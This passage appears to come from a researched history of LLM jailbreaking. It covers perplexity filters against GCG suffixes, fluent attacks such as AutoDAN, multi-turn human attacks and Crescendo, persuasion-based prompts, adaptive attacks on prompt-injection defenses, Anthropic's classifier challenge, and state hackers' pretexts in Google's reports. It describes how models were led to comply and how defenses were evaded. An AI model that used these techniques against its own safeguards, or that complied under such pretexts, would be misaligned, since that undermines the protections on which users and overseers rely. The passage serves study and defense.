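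The tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the original model} - \text{accuracy of the jailbroken answers}}{\text{accuracy of the original model}}$$

The second accuracy counts only questions that the model answered, so it measures the quality of the answers separately from the attack's success rate. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school math problems. PAIR had the largest tax. In one experiment it cut accuracy by 91%, which would leave about 8% of the answers correct.

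| Attack on Llama 3.1 70B | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt that cancel the refusal | No loss |
| Retraining the model to answer again | Little loss |
| Many-shot (a long prompt full of example answers) | Little loss, but it succeeded on under 20% of the biology questions |
| TAP and translation into other languages | More than 40% lost on the hardest math problems |
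| PAIR | More than 80% lost on the hardest math problems |

The loss is therefore not a general result of safety training, since the model could still do the math when the researchers removed its refusal directly. Attacks that rewrite the question did the most damage, and TAP did so even though the researchers had told the model writing its prompts to leave the core of each question alone. GCG adds its suffix without changing the question. On the school problems it succeeded about as often as TAP, but its tax was much lower than TAP's, which was among the highest. Success rates don't measure this advantage of suffixes.

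People who wanted DAN to say something shocking lost nothing if the content was false. Somebody who needs working code or a correct procedure can count only the useful answers, so *p* in the cost formula becomes *p*(1 − *t*), where *t* is the jailbreak tax, the share of accuracy lost. PAIR and TAP got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the disguised math problems, and the largest loss of accuracy for any attack on that model was 26%. Even at that loss, an attacker would get about 73% as many correct answers as from an unrestricted model, and each would cost about a third more. With a tax of 91%, the cost would rise elevenfold.

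None of the eight attacks that Nikolić and colleagues tested used a copied persona. PAIR's prompts use role-play and invented scenarios, but another model writes them anew for each question. A fixed persona that leaves the question intact might degrade the answers less. Without testing this, it is unclear whether people who copied personas also got better answers than they would have from a suffix.

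## Readable prompts against gibberish: filters and fluency, 2023 to 2026

Besides requiring a lot of compute and transferring poorly between models, optimized suffixes don't look like anything a person would type. A provider can measure this with perplexity and reject any message that scores too high. A persona prompt consists of ordinary sentences, so it passes the filter. Such filters alone could have kept suffixes rare if providers used them widely.

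### How the score works

The next table works out the perplexity of two strings of five tokens, using made-up probabilities.

| Token | Probability in an ordinary sentence | Probability in a random string |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 40,000 |
| **Perplexity** | **about 9.6** | **about 18,200** |

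Real perplexity scores don't always separate readable text from gibberish. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the perplexity of three short sentences under GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. "This film is good" scores 137 and "This film is bad" scores 237. Misspelling "good" with one extra letter raises the score to 1,045, which is typical of a GCG prompt.

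Because the score is an average, readable text can also hide gibberish. Suppose a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 18,000 follows a 15-token request with a perplexity of 20. The whole message scores about 975, which a filter can easily catch. The popular human-written jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues tested averaged 677 tokens. If the same suffix follows a persona of that length with a perplexity of 23, the whole message scores only about 28. A filter can still catch the suffix by scoring the message in short windows of, say, ten tokens and rejecting it if any window scores too high.

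### What the filters caught, and what they blocked by mistake

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of three groups of prompts: 1,407 GCG prompts, which they generated by running Zou and colleagues' published code for 50 hours on one GPU; 79 human-written jailbreaks for GPT-4 from a public dataset; and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven other datasets. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000. All of them scored above 200, excluding those that still contained the row of exclamation marks from which the search starts. The human-written jailbreaks scored about the same as ordinary text.

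A simple perplexity threshold would also have blocked many innocent messages. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially short phrases and messages containing foreign words, mathematics, code, spelling mistakes or odd symbols, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together. Length helped because GCG prompts are fairly long, with the suffix following a complete request, while many of the innocent prompts with extremely high scores were very short. On prompts it had not seen in training, the classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks and none of the 23 human-written ones. The human-written sample is small, but the result is expected, since a test for improbable text cannot detect deception in fluent prose.

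In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain and colleagues tested the simpler filter on five open chat models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their test set, so every request passed without a suffix. With a GCG suffix attached, at most 1% passed on any model, and none passed a windowed version of the filter.

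The same filters flagged 6% of ordinary instructions on average, or 9% when they scored text in windows. On Guanaco, the windowed filter flagged 16%. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one in ten innocent requests. They suggested sending high-scoring messages to other defenses, or using the scores to help identify malicious users.

The problem gets worse when attacks are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 carries a suffix, and a filter catches 99% of suffixes but also flags 9% of ordinary messages. Out of a million messages, it would flag 99 attacks and about 90,000 ordinary messages, or roughly 900 for every attack.

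Real user messages may be easier to tell from gibberish than those test sets suggest. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) compared messages from WildChat with 128 strings produced by a GCG-based method. The strings were "fingerprints", secret inputs that let a developer recognize a copy of its model. They weren't jailbreaks, but they came from the same kind of search. Perplexity scores from a language model with about a billion parameters separated the strings from the user messages almost perfectly.

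### Making the search produce fluent text

An attacker who knows about the filter can make low perplexity part of the search's goal. Jain and colleagues did this by changing GCG's loss to

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

The first term rewards a compliant opening, the second rewards low perplexity, and *α* sets their relative weight. With *α* at 0.1, almost all the attacks passed the simple filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With a higher *α*, adding the suffix worked no better than sending the request alone. Cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average success rate from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%.

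They attributed this to weak text optimizers and estimated that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. This leaves little room to satisfy an extra condition. They wrote that text optimizers might or might not improve rapidly.

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem by starting from a fluent text, the original DAN prompt. A language model rewrites this prompt many times to produce the first variants. AutoDAN then scores each variant, as GCG does, by how probable it makes a compliant opening from the target model, and keeps the best. It swaps sentences between variants, replaces words with near-synonyms from high-scoring ones, and has the language model reword some of the results. The method needs no gradients, but it uses the target model's token probabilities, so attackers usually run it on an open model.

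The researchers compared it with GCG and with the unmodified DAN prompt on 520 harmful requests, with and without a perplexity filter. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

| Attack | Perplexity on Vicuna | Success on Vicuna | With filter | Success on Llama 2 | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DAN prompt | 23 | 34% | 34% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG | 1,532 | 97% | 39% | 45% | 0% |
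| AutoDAN | 46 | 98% | 98% | 61% | 61% |

The filter had no effect on either readable attack. It was less effective against GCG on Vicuna than in Jain and colleagues' test, although both teams set their thresholds using requests from the same collection. A filter's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on how it computes its scores.

The DAN row is a poor guide to human-written jailbreaks in general. It covers one prompt from December 2022, which succeeded on only 0.4% of the requests against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The forum prompts that Shen and colleagues tested did far better on a March 2023 version, though with different questions.

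AutoDAN needed about 715 seconds per prompt on one GPU, compared with 922 for GCG, so fluency did not make the search slower. Its prompts also transferred better: those built on Llama 2 succeeded on 66% of requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 17% for GCG's. Liu, Xu and colleagues suspect that GCG overfits to the model whose gradients it follows, while meaningful prompts exploit flaws that many models share. The experiment cannot confirm this, because every AutoDAN prompt was derived from DAN, and the advantage may come from DAN's content rather than from fluency.

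The attack in Basani and Zhang's *GASP* (2024) doesn't need access to the target's internals. They trained a language model to write readable suffixes and appended some of them to harmful requests. A second model graded the target's answers on 21 kinds of harm. To save queries, they chose what to try next by statistically estimating which untested suffixes were most promising. They then retrained the suffix writer on the results. Once trained, it can write a suffix for a new request without a new search. Basani and Zhang report higher success rates than earlier methods, shorter training and faster generation. GASP resembles jailbreaks written by language models, although it still produces a suffix.

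By 2025, researchers were routinely checking new attacks against perplexity filters. *LatentBreak* (2025) tested its attack against three. One averages perplexity over the whole prompt, and the other two score it in windows, one using the target model and the other a separate model. *LatentBreak* notes that some models' perplexity scores are worse than others' at showing where the gibberish is.

### The same fluency limit for every attack

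Each of these studies set its own fluency standard, which makes the attacks hard to compare. Boreiko and colleagues object that perplexity scores from different language models aren't comparable and are hard to explain. They instead counted how often one token follows another in a collection of a trillion tokens and calculated a prompt's perplexity from those counts, so anyone can look up which pair of tokens made the prompt suspicious.

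They then adapted each attack to pass the filter and counted the total arithmetic operations each one used. Under these conditions, success rates on safety-trained models were lower than earlier papers had reported, but the ranking did not shift toward the attacks that write fluent English. Random search kept its large lead, and even the adapted GCG did better than PAIR's readable prompts.

The winning attack places its suffix inside a fixed, readable template, as LAA does, so a person has written part of the prompt. Boreiko and colleagues also found that effective attacks relied on rare pairs of tokens, some typical of Reddit posts or computer code. This text looks odd, but not odd enough for the filter to reject it.

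These results weaken the hopes Jain and colleagues had for perplexity filters in 2023. An attacker with the model's weights and a suitable search can stay within a fluency limit and still succeed most of the time. An attacker without the weights also needs the suffix to transfer from another model, which this comparison did not test.

### Whether gibberish is a human prompt in disguise

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, asked why meaningless strings work. They had the open model Vicuna-13B paraphrase harmful requests with GCG suffixes attached, and the paraphrases were often coherent instructions. In one example, a suffix containing fragments of words about laughter and mathematics became a request to explain identity theft humorously, using mathematical concepts. Vicuna's answer to the original prompt was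 also humorous and used mathematical concepts.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, tested whether the paraphrases captured what the suffix meant to the model. Each saw one of the model's answers and two paraphrases of the same harmful request with different suffixes, then chose the one that had produced the answer. They were right 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

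The researchers then sorted 100 paraphrased prompts by strategy:

| Strategy in the paraphrase | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Ask for a particular output format, such as a poem | 25 |
| Ask for the answer as computer code | 23 |
| Change the tone | 17 |
| Role-play | 10 |
| Ask for another language | 8 |
| None (the suffix disappeared) | 17 |

The researchers concluded that GCG's suffixes use the same strategies as human-written jailbreaks. The strategies do overlap, but in very different proportions. Role-play appeared in ten of these 100 prompts, while some kind of pretending appeared in 76 of the 78 forum prompts that Liu, Deng and colleagues sorted in 2023. Code may have such a large share because many of the test requests concern hacking. The study covered a single model, the researchers sorted the prompts themselves, and a model that has to paraphrase gibberish may invent some of the meaning.

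Their defense experiments also suggest that the strategy is only part of the explanation and that the particular tokens matter too. Before answering, the defended model paraphrased each prompt ten times and followed the majority verdict on whether to refuse. On Vicuna, this cut success rates from 100% to 12% for GCG, 40% for PAIR and 52% for AutoDAN. If a GCG suffix worked only through its hidden meaning, paraphrasing should have weakened it about as much as it weakened the readable attacks. But the test used only 50 requests per attack, and on Llama 2 the defense reduced AutoDAN's success almost as much as GCG's.

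When Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase every message, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as without an attack, but the quality of the models' answers to ordinary questions dropped by about 10%. ChatGPT mostly ignored the suffix when paraphrasing, while Vicuna turned it into an instruction, so how much of the suffix a paraphrase keeps depends on the model that writes it.

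### How much fluency explains

A filter can affect attackers only if a provider uses it, and there is little evidence that providers do. Boreiko and colleagues write that the chipmaker Nvidia recommends a filter of this kind for systems in production, which suggests that Nvidia considers it practical but doesn't show how many chatbots run one. Neither Alon and Kamfonas nor Jain and colleagues tested a filter in a live product.

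In 2023, however, gibberish suffixes still worked on ChatGPT. Willison's pasted suffix worked in July, and Kolter's worked in front of an audience in December, five months after the method became public. Both would almost certainly have failed under a threshold as strict as the one in Jain and colleagues' study. OpenAI may have had a looser filter, or one that it switched on and off.

The timing also counts against filters as the main explanation. Users had been sharing personas since December 2022, before GCG existed. Poor transfer would have limited the use of suffixes even if no provider had measured perplexity.

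Readability helps even without a filter, because a person can repair a readable prompt by hand. Jain and colleagues noted that people don't check the messages sent to a language model, so an attacker gains little from making an attack look natural unless software checks them.

Fluency offers little protection against filters that don't rely on perplexity. Chu and colleagues' detection models caught AutoDAN's prompts, and OpenAI's November 2023 update blocked most of the known personas, though the prompts and personas were in readable English. A perplexity filter would have given human-written jailbreaks an advantage over raw suffixes, but a provider could still have collected the popular jailbreaks and trained against them.

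## 2024 to 2025: people break defenses that had stopped automated attacks

By mid-2024, several teams had trained models to resist jailbreaks, for example by disrupting a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. They tested these defenses with automated attacks such as GCG and PAIR, each of which had to succeed with a single message, and reported attack success rates close to zero.

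In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, try to break the defenses. Nearly all the testers had examined at least three leading language models before their release. They worked in a chat window like ChatGPT's and could send as many messages as they liked, but they could not see the model's weights or probabilities or edit its replies.

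### Thirty minutes per request

The testers tried to get answers to 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The first tester had 30 minutes for each request. If the answer covered only part of the request, a second tester started over without seeing the first one's work. A reviewer checked every claimed success. If the reviewer rejected one, a third tester tried the request, and a second reviewer checked the result. GPT-4o was then used to check whether each accepted answer was harmful, which removed 6% to 12% of the successes that reviewers had accepted.

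The targets were four protected versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. RR disrupts the model's internal activity when harmful content appears, which usually turns the answer into gibberish. LAT trains the model while pushing its internal activity in harmful directions. DERTA teaches the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. CYGNET is a commercial product from Gray Swan that uses the same idea as RR. The researchers also ran six automated attacks on RR, LAT and DERTA.

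| Defense | GCG | PAIR | Any of the six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 2.9% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 29.6% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

According to the paper's summary, people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses with reported single-digit success rates for automated attacks. This describes LAT and CYGNET best. RR stopped people about half the time, and DERTA also did poorly against the automated attacks that Li and colleagues ran. CYGNET's 0% rates for automated attacks come from its developers, who may have used a different system prompt, so Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human result.

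Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defense. At $20 an hour, each success cost about $4 to $6, not counting failed attempts. CYGNET had done better than RR against automated attacks, but the testers broke it more often.

Three tactics worked on all four defenses: hiding the request among harmless text or symbols, building up to it through innocuous messages, and asking directly. Other tactics worked on only some defenses. Testers had often beaten CYGNET by asking it to say the opposite of what it meant. One tester found that this almost never worked on LAT and switched to asking for a different tone, which succeeded. An automated attack that always uses the same method cannot switch tactics like this.

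The researchers also tested "unlearning", a method that tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of training it to refuse. They used 43 biology questions whose answers could help someone cause harm. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and found 30 minutes too short, so the researchers removed the time limit and stopped the experiment after 240 total hours of work. The testers' success rate was still 25.6 percentage points higher than the combined rate of all six automated attacks.

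### More messages, more time and more people

The human testers had several advantages besides skill, including the ability to send more than one message. About 92% of their successful HarmBench conversations needed more than one, while every automated attack was limited to one. Li and colleagues did not test people limited to one message or automated attacks that could hold a conversation, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of human skill from the effect of extra messages. They suggested both tests for future research.

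*M2S* (2025) provides some evidence on the first point. It used simple rules to combine each successful conversation from the Scale AI study into a single message, and it reports that these messages kept the high success rate of the originals. The conversation may therefore matter most for discovering what works, after which an attacker can send the result in one message. But the study used only conversations that had already succeeded, and it counted any answer that scored at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 as a success, which can include partial answers.

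Each tester stopped after 30 minutes, and up to three testers could work on a request. The automated attacks ran for a fixed number of steps with HarmBench's default settings, and longer runs might have found more jailbreaks. Li and colleagues estimate that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks and accept that a comparison at equal cost could turn out differently. But the time limit also held the testers back, since a real attacker usually wants one particular answer and can spend much longer on it. The judging was also stricter for people, because a human success needed approval from more reviewers.

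The choice of defenses also favored the testers. Li and colleagues picked defenses whose developers had reported low success rates for automated attacks, so any other method was likely to look good by comparison. The results for DERTA suggest this effect. Automated attacks broke it more often than any other defense, and the testers' lead was smallest there, at 19.6 points. The researchers wrote that their results do not show that human testing is superior.

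### Why a conversation is harder to defend than a message

A chatbot's reply depends on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If *m* stands for the user's messages and *r* for the model's replies, the model chooses its reply at turn *t* from the distribution

$$P(r_t \mid m_1, r_1, m_2, r_2, \dots, m_t)$$

A filter that checks each message separately can miss an attack in which only the sequence is harmful. Safety training often has the same gap. According to Li and colleagues, developers frequently use single-message conversations to train models to refuse.

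Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, exploited these weaknesses with a jailbreak they called Crescendo. The user begins with a harmless general question about a related subject, then asks for a little more each time, referring to what the model has just written. The user barely has to mention the forbidden subject because the model has already written about it. They compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" technique, in which someone who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. They suggest that Crescendo works because language models tend to continue patterns and give particular weight to recent text, especially their own.

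The researchers first tried Crescendo by hand on ten tasks and seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, with up to four attempts per task. When a model refused, they usually edited the message and resent it, or started over if the website did not allow editing. They succeeded in 69 of 70 cases. In two of the successes, a filter on Google's Gemini website removed the answer after the model had written it, and the researchers confirmed the jailbreak through a version without the filter. The tasks ranged from instructions for making weapons to a rant about inflation full of swear words, so the 69 successes are not equally serious.

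*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), a survey of such attacks, points out that Crescendo depends on the model remembering the conversation, so models that keep no history or can hold little text are harder to attack this way. But a chatbot without that memory would be of little use. Defenses are also harder to test with conversations. A benchmark can store a fixed list of single messages, but Russinovich and colleagues note that each later message in an attack depends on how the model replied. This difficulty may be one reason developers tested their defenses with single messages.

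A provider can check the answer or the whole conversation instead of each message, as the two Gemini cases show. But being strict about the whole conversation can make a model harder to use. Scale AI's testers found that once RR had produced gibberish, they usually had to start a new conversation. One reported that even asking what doctors do could trigger it, because the answer would eventually mention disease. Another wrote that, as a user, they would avoid all of the protected models because the models were too restrictive.

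Jailbreaks can also use the persuasion found in ordinary conversation. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, marketing and other fields. These include citing evidence, appealing to authority or emotion, making threats, and using the foot-in-the-door technique. The paper mentions the "grandma exploit", in which a Reddit user got a bomb recipe through an emotional appeal.

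The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on between 100 and 230 examples to rewrite harmful requests using a given persuasion technique, since ordinary safety-trained models often refused to do this. GPT-4 then rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. Within ten trials, the method succeeded on more than 92% of requests to Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study is good evidence that models respond to persuasion, but it doesn't show how persuasive ordinary users are, because a model wrote the prompts. Unlike GCG, however, the techniques are familiar from everyday arguments.

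### What Microsoft's red team found

After more than 80 red-team operations against Microsoft's products, Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that basic techniques often work as well as gradient methods. They cite Crescendo as a highly effective technique, but this is not an independent assessment, because Russinovich, one of Crescendo's inventors, also co-wrote the report.

The red team explains that the model is usually one part of a larger product, and the best attacks combine several weaknesses. In one operation, the team used instructions in a less common language to learn the names of a product's internal functions. It then planted instructions in material the system would read, which made the system write a program that called those functions and extracted private user data. The team wrote all the prompts by hand. In another operation, a model that accepts images usually refused illegal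 requests typed as text but often complied when the instructions appeared on a picture, an easier route that a gradient search over the text alone would have missed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also argue that attackers avoid expensive methods because most models are cheap to jailbreak. This is plausible and fits the costs worked out earlier, but they infer it without data on attackers. They also observe that handmade jailbreaks circulate on forums much more widely than suffixes, but they give no counts.

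As its workload grew, the team moved from fully manual testing to testing with the help of PyRIT, a software package that can run TAP, PAIR and an automated version of Crescendo. People still decide what to test and judge answers that a language model can't assess reliably, such as technical instructions in chemistry. The report advises trying simple techniques first, but simple attacks can be automated too.

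### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) was the most thorough challenge to the published defenses. The 14 researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 defenses against adaptive attacks with large budgets to see whether an attacker could break each one at all, regardless of cost.

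They used four kinds of attacker, all of which repeatedly propose an attack, score it and improve it:

- The gradient attacker was GCG.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that wrote a prompt, saw the target's output and a score, and tried again, five times per session. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each case and updated the attacker's weights to favor what had worked. They also gave it the methods section of the paper that described the defense.
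- The search attacker used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write variations on earlier attempts and another model to rate them, with up to 800 queries per case.
- The human attackers were more than 500 entrants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Only two of the 12 defenses target jailbreaks, and the other ten target prompt injection (planted instructions). No defense faced all four kinds of attacker.

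| Defense | Target | Attackers used | Automated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Jailbreaks | Gradient, reinforcement learning | 96% with gradients, 98% with reinforcement learning |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | Succeeded in every case |
| Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |
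| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | Search, people | 96% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Search, people | 95% or more |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Prompt injection | Search, people | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Prompt injection | Search, people | 71% |
| MELON | Prompt injection | Search, people | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The figures in the rows from Spotlighting to PIGuard are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some other models resisted better. With GPT-5 Mini, for example, the search succeeded against Spotlighting 47% of the time.

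The gradient attack ran only against RPO, where it did almost as well as reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't directly compare gradient attacks with human attackers. Nasr and colleagues still call current gradient attacks unreliable and recommend methods that work with whole texts. Like Carlini in his 2024 talk, they contrast language models with image classifiers, for which a simple algorithm was the best attack. The algorithms for text were slow, expensive and hard to tune, and skilled people often did better. They argue that attacking a language model is in this respect more like ordinary computer security, where human ingenuity finds most new attacks.

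#### How people compared with the search

The researchers compared people with the search attacker on 29 scenarios, each combining a model, a defense and a task. Entrants had to plant text that would trick an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as email and Slack) into carrying out the attacker's task. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%.

This comparison counts hundreds of people as one attacker and gives the search only one run per scenario. Luck plays a large part in a search, and more runs would help. If every scenario were equally hard and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs would be

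$$1 - (1 - 0.69)^k$$

Three runs would then succeed 97% of the time. Some scenarios are harder than others, so the real gain would be smaller, but the human lead would probably still shrink.

The results are closer when the search is compared with individuals. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. Most individual submissions failed, and with MELON in place, for example, at most 2.4% succeeded on any model. A large crowd can therefore be a very strong attacker even when its typical member is not, as in the jailbreak forums of 2023.

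#### A better automated attacker

In a 2024 test by Li and colleagues, six automated attacks together broke Circuit Breakers, which they call RR, on 8.3% of the requests, while people broke it on 51.7%. A year later, the reinforcement-learning attack broke it on every request. The two teams may have used different requests and judges, and the later attack used more information than a person in a chat window has, because its score drew partly on the model's probabilities. Still, it seems likely that much of the human lead in 2024 came from the weakness of that year's automated attacks.

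The successful automated attacks also looked more like human-written jailbreaks than like GCG's suffixes. Against RPO, the reinforcement-learning attacker used a made-up spy thriller as a pretext. Other attacks imitated the system's own instructions or presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete first. All of these attacks were in readable English. Research on automated attackers that write this way, including ones that hold whole conversations, has since become its own field.

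### Why a defense can look stronger than it is

Suppose that *S*(*a*) is the success rate of attack *a* against a defense, *A* is the set of all possible attacks, and *B* is the much smaller set in a benchmark. Then

$$\max_{a \in B} S(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} S(a)$$

A benchmark can therefore underestimate the strength of the strongest attack but never overestimate it. Developers widen the gap between measured and actual strength when they adjust a defense until the attacks in *B* fail and then publish the result, because attacks outside *B* may still work. Researchers also collected the attacks in *B* because they worked on earlier models, and newer models have often been trained against them.

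Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. None of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, their prompt injection benchmark, succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defense, but the search attacker succeeded 75% of the time. The benchmark's attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, according to its developers, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers add that defenses with near-zero results on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack. Gilmer and colleagues had seen much the same in 2018 with the best defense for classifiers of handwritten digits.

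The four defenses in the Scale AI study had a slightly different weakness, which appeared in conversations. Their developers had tested them with single messages. Li and colleagues left out any defense whose developers had trained it against a particular attack, so these four had not simply learned to block the benchmark's prompts.

Human testers are also a limited sample of attackers, so a defense that survives them may still fail against someone else. Nasr and colleagues therefore write that testing can fail to break a defense but cannot prove it secure. They still think filters are somewhat useful for stopping careless or unskilled attackers. But some of those filters hurt performance on ordinary tasks. In AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of these tasks without PIGuard and only 39% with it.

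### A week against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic had people attack its new defense before relying on it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the defense as a pair of filters, one for the user's messages and one for the model's answers. Anthropic wrote a list of allowed and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution, and had Claude generate many example prompts and answers from it. Some examples were translated or written in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained the filters on these examples, so they learned to recognize the forbidden subject in many forms.

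In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to beat a prototype of the filters, for a prize of up to $15,000. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody did, but the prototype also refused too many harmless questions and took too much computation. Anthropic then built a version that needed less computation and tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

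Willison objected to the first test's standard because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap.

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight questions about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of the four had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that was borderline universal. The work by all participants came to about 925 hours for each one who passed. A successful conversation in the Scale AI study took about a quarter of an hour, though the goal there was a single answer.

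Willison's objection also applies to this test. All 339 participants passed the first question, and the published count may include only people who passed it.

Anthropic lists the most successful strategies in general terms: ciphers and encodings that hid the answer from the output filter, role-play, replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, and prompt injection. Only some of these are plain-language methods like those of the 2023 forums, but none are computed suffixes. The absence of suffixes is only weak evidence against them, because the participants had no access to Claude's weights and only a week to work.

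Two features of the test made it easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In a real product, it could have updated them and investigated users who repeatedly set them off.

Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a later version for more than 1,700 hours. No attack made it answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. British and American government institutes and the research organization FAR.AI also attacked various versions of the system.

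## 2025 to 2026: what reports of real misuse show

We depend mostly on the companies that run the models to learn what spies and fraudsters typed, because forum collections show only which prompts people shared and experiments show only which attacks can work. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on misuse they have caught, and security firms add what they find on criminal forums. These companies have products to sell or reputations to protect, so it matters who reported each case.

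### Copied prompts fail on Gemini

The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks government-backed hackers and propaganda campaigns. Its report *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) describes how groups Google already knew of had used the Gemini web app. Google identified these users by technical signals, including the servers they worked from, and then examined their prompts, partly by hand and partly with a language model.

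Hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, with Iran and China the most active. Google found only a handful of jailbreak attempts, and none that were "original or persistent". Users copied a public jailbreak prompt and changed the final instruction, for example to a request for ransomware. One group got a harmless script for converting data between formats, but Gemini refused to write the same script in another programming language. The group then tried a different public prompt to get a tool for flooding a website with traffic, and gave up when Gemini refused again. Other users reworded a refused request or sent it again, also without success.

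State-backed hackers had therefore turned to the kind of jailbreak prompts that Reddit users shared in 2023, and these no longer worked. In Shen and colleagues' tests, a few rewordings were often enough to make a blocked prompt work again, but the hackers barely tried rewording theirs. They may have had little reason to, since Gemini already helped them translate texts, fix code and understand published vulnerabilities. Google compared the Chinese groups' requests to those of an IT administrator.

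This report is better evidence about suffixes than most because Google found the users through their hacking operations rather than through prompts flagged by a filter. A suffix in those conversations would therefore have been no more likely to escape notice than any other prompt. However, the report covers only one product and the groups that Google could identify, so it would miss a careful group with an untraceable account. Google also had an interest in reporting that its safeguards held.

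### False pretexts work better

Ten months later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described jailbreaks that did work. A China-linked hacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system, and Gemini declined. The hacker then claimed to be competing in a capture-the-flag contest, where contestants break into practice systems, and Gemini gave useful help. After that, the hacker began many requests about phishing and break-ins with the same story.

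An Iranian group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros met refusals while researching custom malware. Its members claimed to be students finishing a university project or writers working on a cybersecurity article. They also pasted in a script that contained the address of their control server and its encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

These pretexts give the model a reason why its rules permit the request, whereas DAN orders it to drop them. Wei and colleagues' "competing objectives" still apply, since the model has learned both to help security students and to refuse criminals, and the text alone may not show which one is asking. Google acknowledged that the same questions would be harmless coming from a real contestant. A model that refused all of them would turn away many honest users.

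Later editions of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describe similar cases. The February edition (2026) reported that APT31, a Chinese group, posed as a security researcher trying out a new tool, then directed Gemini to analyze test results against specific targets in the United States. The May edition (2026) reported that a group called UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while it looked for flaws in the software of TP-Link routers. Google called this "persona-driven jailbreaking, a simple form of prompt injection".

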